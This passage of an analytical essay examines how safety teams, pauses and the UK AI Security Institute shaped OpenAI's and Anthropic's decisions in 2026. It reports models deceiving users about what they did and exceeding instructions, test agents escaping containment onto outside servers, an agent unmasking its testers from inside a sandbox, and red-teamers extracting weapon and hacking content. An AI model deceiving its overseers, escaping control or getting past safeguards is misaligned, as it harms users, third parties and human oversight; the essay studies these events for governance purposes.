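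The LessWrong essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* illustrates the difference between advice and a veto with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not prevent it. The essay proposes that several groups approve any risky decision and that each be able to call an emergency halt.

The people who ran OpenAI's tests also changed often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to other work in July 2024. By April 2025 his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several others.

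The framework mostly covered releases. In 2026, models began to cause problems while OpenAI was still training and testing them, and the company added earlier points at which someone could stop the work.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| During training and tests (August 2026) | Staff have 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false | The safety, security and research teams that receive the alert |
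| Before a frontier training run (proposed in September 2026) | Senior managers review a written safety argument | The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
| Before staff use and before public release (November 2026) | OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, under the oversight of a board committee |

The 30-minute rule comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the reviews between stages come from its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The vetoes are less firm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable) an "aspirational north star". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI has begun applying the guidelines and wants the performance reviews of managers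 who run training to cover safety.

Even a formal veto might be awkward to use. Two of the three people who would hold it also lead research. Since July, OpenAI's head of safety systems has reported to the executive in charge of both research and safety (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026), and so might have to block a run that their own manager wanted.

### A model that failed its tests

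On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference was due to open, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two ways than GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. It was more deceptive, sometimes failing to tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond its instructions, continuing without permission and at times turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Journal's report that researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Jain described the decision to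 shelve the release as a trade-off, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after its testers objected, which is good evidence that a safety judgement reached the people who decide. The public accounts do not show who had the final word or whether anyone argued for launching.

The cancellation was also a moderate setback for OpenAI, which kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that the cancellation was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, because a customer who gives an AI agent a long task needs an honest report of what it did. The safety case against this model was therefore largely a commercial case too. The episode can't show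 what OpenAI would have done if a model that customers were likely to love had done badly in the tests.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds, and discusses the decision alongside a summer of incidents and calls to slow down. Those probably made the decision easier. But OpenAI could not have learned from incidents elsewhere that this model was more deceptive than the last one. The company needed tests of whether the model was honest and stayed within its permissions, which alignment researchers study. Without those tests, it might have learned about the problem from customers after release.

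### Stopping work already under way

The summer's most serious incident began as an OpenAI security test. The company had assigned AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, to find and exploit software flaws in a closed environment. In July the agents broke out and ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

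OpenAI staff had noticed the warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board about a month before 27 June, and also saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the agents broke out again, unnoticed, two days after staff cleaned up one escape.

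Insiders had therefore produced the warning, but it took a breach of another company's systems to bring about a large change. OpenAI interrupted its work at least four times that summer and autumn:

- By 20 July it had paused staff access to a model for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that it added new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access.
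- Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools.
- In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

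The August pause offers some evidence that OpenAI's safety framework mattered. On 7 August the company determined that its coming Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability. The rules it adopted in April 2025, which Candela helped to prepare, required safeguards during development at that level, and the pause is consistent with them. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company insisted the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards, not only a response to the breach. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, because much of it dated from 2023.

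OpenAI paused training in September after a research model found a gap in the company's network filtering and used it to query a public chatbot. In June, staff had seen a more worrying pattern and let the test go on. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that in September monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the run and said it would start a new one with more alignment work. However, the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes the "Control Room" system that OpenAI later disclosed, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

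The pauses set OpenAI back more than the cancelled release did. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of accepting a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The net loss may have been smaller than it appears, because OpenAI might have had other uses for chips that a pause left idle. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that in September the company was so short of computing capacity that it stopped selling its $200 subscription to new customers.

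Besides running tests, staff could influence the labs by leaving. Several senior safety people had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would go if OpenAI did not pause. Freedman was speaking from outside the company, but the possibility of departures gives staff the kind of bargaining power that the agricultural colleges had over the Tennessee Valley Authority. Employees also organised across companies. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, signed a petition with 1,385 others asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff.

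Outside pressure was building over the same weeks. By 10 August, before OpenAI announced its first training pause, lawmakers from both parties and state officials across the country were calling for new scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety.

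OpenAI probably paused when it did more because of incidents and public pressure than because of its safety staff's advice. The staff's influence is easier to see in what the company did with the pause, such as monitoring models' written reasoning and requiring more evidence of alignment before training continued. The AIDS activists' influence was also clearest in the details.

### Anthropic's delays

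Anthropic at first took a different position. In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It had already disclosed three security incidents of its own, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In each, its models got into outside systems because someone had misconfigured the test network.

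In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes the suspension as temporary and limited to some of the tests that gave models such access. Whether it was full or partial, the incidents explain it well. The suspension would have made the tests worse, since a model that works online is hard to assess offline, but Anthropic's customers could go on using its products.

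Anthropic's decision of 30 November is more informative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on later models.

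A six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Anthropic says no accident forced it to make either change.

Even so, Anthropic may have had reasons for the delay other than pressure from its staff. Amodei announced it in an essay that also proposed legislation, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to a company that has already accepted some restraint. OpenAI's pauses had also reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting. thezvi had argued in September that Anthropic's lead at the high end allowed it to hold back.

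It is also hard to say who counts as an insider at a company like Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces his work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed. When someone from the safety community runs the company, that community's ideas can affect decisions without a safety team having to persuade the leadership, but the same person must also weigh the company's revenue and its rivals.

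### Safety teams that lost their place

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. Both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other teams.

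In February 2026 the company also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left by August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. In a larger reorganisation in July, OpenAI placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president who now oversees both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Jain took over his job on an interim basis.

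Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the company's reasons for the integration in a memo to staff. He said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate, and that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The second reason has some merit, because a team that first sees a model just before its launch can do little about how engineers trained it. But as Tom's Guide points out, a separate team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. It is also harder for safety staff to argue with colleagues when they share a manager and deadlines.

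The cancelled release is a partial test of Chen's argument. Less than three months after the reorganisation, Jain publicly explained why OpenAI would not release a model. Safety staff had still affected a release after losing their separate chain of command. The case is less informative about Superalignment, whose long-term research OpenAI could drop without delaying any product. Any loss from dropping it may not be apparent for years.

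Some staff close to the launches thought the new arrangements inadequate. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of them, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* summarises its argument that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". Robinson wanted layers of protection like those at a nuclear power plant, so that one person's mistake could not become a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson had unusual knowledge of how the company documents risk, but the essay is one person's judgement of a culture he had decided to leave.

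That same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three believe this was a pretext and that OpenAI fired them for their advocacy. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied this and said its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It has not made that evidence public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

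Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI made such monitoring one of its main safeguards but dismissed both researchers two months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set "AI Safety Levels", which required stricter safeguards for more capable models, but left the higher levels largely undefined. The company wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready.

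Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would no longer abide by the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) instead divided its safeguards into those it would pursue whatever its rivals did and a more ambitious set that it recommended to the whole industry. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

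Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Second, US government policy had shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the higher-level protections, such as keeping a model's files safe from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition".

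In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The essay also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was committing itself irrevocably.

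Both sides have a point. The promise included a way out from the start, but it was much less prominent than the promise itself. The safety community was also divided, so it would be wrong to describe the revision simply as business managers defeating safety staff.

Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and to put the third level of safeguards into use in May 2025. It also says it could do this at reasonable cost. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which compliance might have become very expensive or impossible. The policy therefore changed what Anthropic built, but the company never had to show that it would give up a model to comply.

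The goals that replaced the promise are easier to meet and somewhat easier to check. In February, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways past the company's filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. But the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

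In 2026, the written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI were a poor guide to what either company would do. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, even though its leaders had kept the right to reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

The labs' safety frameworks may have mattered more outside the companies that wrote them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Californian and European rules. A practice that safety researchers helped establish as voluntary is now partly compulsory, so a company can no longer drop all of it by rewriting its own policy.

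### Sixteen companies and the White House

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most closely watched labs, so their record may not be typical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, supporting safety research and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

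The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the original text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and did not count press reports, leaks or outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

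These scores measure public evidence, which is not quite the same as conduct. They can understate what a company does, since it may protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and some of the signatories mostly do not develop models. Scores can also be too generous. One indicator covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, and only the company's own documents count as evidence. OpenAI earned the highest overall score on a record that includes 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team.

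The companies known for hiring safety researchers scored well, but this does not show that the researchers were the reason. Frontier Model Forum members are also mostly large companies that signed the commitments early, and the study has no scores from before the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment and what they would have done anyway. Such reports would also help measure the influence of safety staff.

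### What researchers expected the labs to do

Another way to learn how labs make decisions is to ask people who have worked there. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics. The interviewers found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes.

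Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier labs took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. Almost all participants favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that developers must not cross.

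Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more of their advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The interviewers also asked whether labs would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such a model internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought the decision would depend on the company or on government action.

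Participants gave mostly commercial reasons for holding a model back. In twelve interviews, they mentioned the advantage of denying competitors a useful tool, and in ten, that a lab might get more value from scarce computing power by using it for its own research. Participants mentioned security or the danger of letting capabilities spread in only six interviews. In ten, they cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release. "Holding a model back is expensive," said one participant, a start-up founder.

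These answers suggest that a lab can have good business reasons to keep its best model to itself, so a withheld model is not necessarily a victory for safety staff. Safety procedures that focus on public release also leave a gap, because if the most capable models stay inside the company, its researchers may use them heavily without a launch to trigger a review. OpenAI's newer rules for training and staff use address part of this problem.

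The study has clear limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the sample may favour those who already found the subject important. For some results, the researchers used Claude, a model made by one of the frontier labs, to classify what participants had said. The interviews covered what labs would do in future, not whether a safety team had ever changed an executive's decision.

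By November 2026 some of the predictions looked less speculative. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame, staff said some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never be released. Options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the labs and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted either option for its whole next generation of models, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove its risks.

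## What has the British institute been able to do, and on whose terms?

The UK institute has tested many of the leading models before their release, found weaknesses in every system it examined, and helped convince a Prime Minister that AI might escape human control. It has no legal right to see these models, which companies share by agreement. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those companies to withhold new ones.

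### A research team inside a ministry

The companies were involved in the institute's beginnings. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park.

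The government made the institute a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave it no regulatory power. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that ministers did not leave all the testing to others because only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, which require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent may look alarming but omit the most important step, and the people who would notice may well work for the state.

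By May 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The 80,000 Hours job board also advertised UK government posts to the AI safety community. Adam Beaumont, the interim director that spring, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Few safety researchers have had such direct access to a head of government.

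Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), roughly half what Ahmed mentioned for alignment jobs at Anthropic. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they expect to leave eventually, and a tester who may later want a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This is only a possible pressure, and the institute has not been lenient in its published results.

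The institute's parent department, DSIT, also has mixed aims. Its February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both the institute's new name and a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Officials were therefore seeking to work with Anthropic as an economic partner while their colleagues looked for faults in its products.

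Published figures for the British institute's budget differ mainly because they cover different periods. Kore and Dhawan's figure of about £100 million is for 2024, when the institute was new. In May 2026 the New York Times put the institute's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million) but gave no period. In November the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* that the US institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

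The Associated Press comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate £360 million would last six years, twice as long as the institute has existed, so it very probably includes money for future years. The £100 million was probably also meant to last more than a year, since the institute then employed only dozens of researchers. Even with £60 million a year, the institute could not afford to train a frontier model.

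### From an agreement to a published result

The institute needs a company's consent to begin an evaluation. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Access then improved. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

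These agreements let the testers use a model, but its maker does not tell them how it was built and trained. They can observe how it behaves but have to guess why.

Testers then examine what the model can do and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. The New York Times watched four experts test the safeguards of a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients for anthrax. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

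The institute's red team had also recently attacked OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and got hacking tips out of it in about six hours. The team shares such findings with the company concerned. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said the team's leader, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

Six hours is hard to judge on its own, because a determined criminal can spare the time but may not have the team's skill or software. Comparisons between models are more useful. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Safeguards were improving, though unevenly, and the institute's testers still found a way through every system they tried.

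The work on Anthropic's Mythos focused on the model's capabilities. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The British institute, AISI, was the only government body outside the US with access. It tested Mythos on simulations of longer attacks and on capture-the-flag challenges, small hacking puzzles in which the model must break in and find hidden text. AISI reported continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the simulations.

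One of those simulations reproduces a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, according to the campaign group PauseAI. By May the institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster than a person.

The institute published its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, early enough for security experts to use them. The same month, the government wrote to business leaders about the cyber risks of new models. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, from the trade association techUK, presented this warning alongside the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

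The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. At the newer rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold before. Results can go out of date within months, which is one reason the institute wants to see each new model early.

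The testers' methods have weak points. In April 2026 they described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox, a sealed-off system meant to hide who is running the test. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the team's research. The institute now studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

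The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. That is sensible when a finding amounts to instructions for an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how many flaws the companies fixed.

### Which fixes can outsiders confirm?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing the department's annual report. Computer Weekly reports that Narayan has described the work as helping developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Davies has said much the same about the red team. All three accounts come from the institute, its minister or sympathetic observers.

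In Parliament, the companies were positive but less specific. On 4 December 2026, White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told the chair of a Commons committee that the company greatly values its work with the institute on the safety and security of its models (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). The statement confirms the cooperation but does not identify anything Anthropic changed as a result.

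OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the same committee what they would do if the institute or the security services warned them that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate at once and could stop training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Both added that they cannot always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

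These promises are public, which makes them awkward to break, but they leave each company to decide what counts as convincing. The institute is in a similar position to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations executives can reject, except that the institute's staff don't work for the companies and can go to ministers.

Companies probably fix at least some of what the testers report, since known flaws are embarrassing and often easy to repair. It is less clear how much the institute adds. Anthropic credits its own scaling policy with some of its better filters, so stronger safeguards may come more from staff inside the labs than from outside testers. Dated records of each finding, repair and retest would help distinguish their contributions.

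### Inspect and the institutes abroad

Other testers have followed the institute's example and adopted its software, Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. A team can write a test once and use it on several models, which makes results easier to compare, and new organisations don't have to build their own tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the US. They think it could become the industry standard.

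Inspect does not depend on privileged access to unreleased models, so it can remain influential even if the institute falls out with a company or a foreign government. Its widespread use is evidence that evaluators find it practical, but provides little evidence about whether their results change anyone's decisions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. That count is probably too high, since some members of the international network had no working institute when Kore and Dhawan examined it. Britain also cannot take credit for all the rest, since the US announced its institute in the same month that Britain did.

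The link to Australia is better documented. Leung travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, a researcher at the University of Sydney who helped organise the visit, told the New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. By May 2026 the Trump administration was also considering model-vetting rules that had some similarities to the British approach.

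### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Britain had some warning that its access might not last. In January 2025 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025), but by November 2026 the institute still had no power to demand a model. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said Britain needed a realistic plan or would risk "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners" (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*).

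In September Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of US organisations. The Financial Times reported that the company had withheld it from the British institute. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who replied in general terms about AI's risks and benefits. A government spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

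Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, gave a similar answer in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" and assuring the committee that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners". He also wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

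That defence is reasonable but limited. If rival companies reach similar abilities at about the same time, a test of one model gives a rough idea of what the others can do. But it does not show how good the missing model's safeguards are, because each company builds its own.

Members of Parliament had found the institute hard to reach. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chaired the business committee, complained in a letter that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. Summer holidays may explain some of the delay, but the institute was speaking to companies every day while the MPs waited. According to Guston, a body between science and politics should answer separately to both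 sides.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its stated purpose, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior US official told Politico this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

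The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding software flaws can also give its user a list of targets, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems first. The day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. But Britain was a close ally with an established testing programme, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* treated the request as a change of US policy, despite what the official said. The US may have reviewed earlier models first and then let the British see them before release.

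According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, the companies had to choose between turning away the institute and displeasing the Trump administration. Anthropic appeared to comply with the administration. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, so it had probably not lost interest in British testing. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month, although the other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

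A British official confirmed the White House request to Bloomberg, but ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* calls this a reversal of the White House ban and credits the minister's lobbying. Narayan described several weeks of talks with the US government and the labs, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

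Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and a Telegraph report on 11 October that Britain would regain early access to new systems. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld that model since its launch. The only model Narayan named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so his announcement did not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

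The episode showed that the institute needed the consent of the companies' government as well as that of the companies themselves. Its technical reputation did not prevent the interruption, and diplomats and a minister had to end it because the institute's staff could not. Unlike the agricultural colleges in the Tennessee Valley, Britain's testers could not obstruct anyone who ignored them. The labs valued their skills, but a US company could release a model without them.

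A British law that compelled access would give the institute more leverage over a reluctant company, but it would help less if the US government forbade that access. Narayan said, in remarks The Indian Express carried from Reuters, that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

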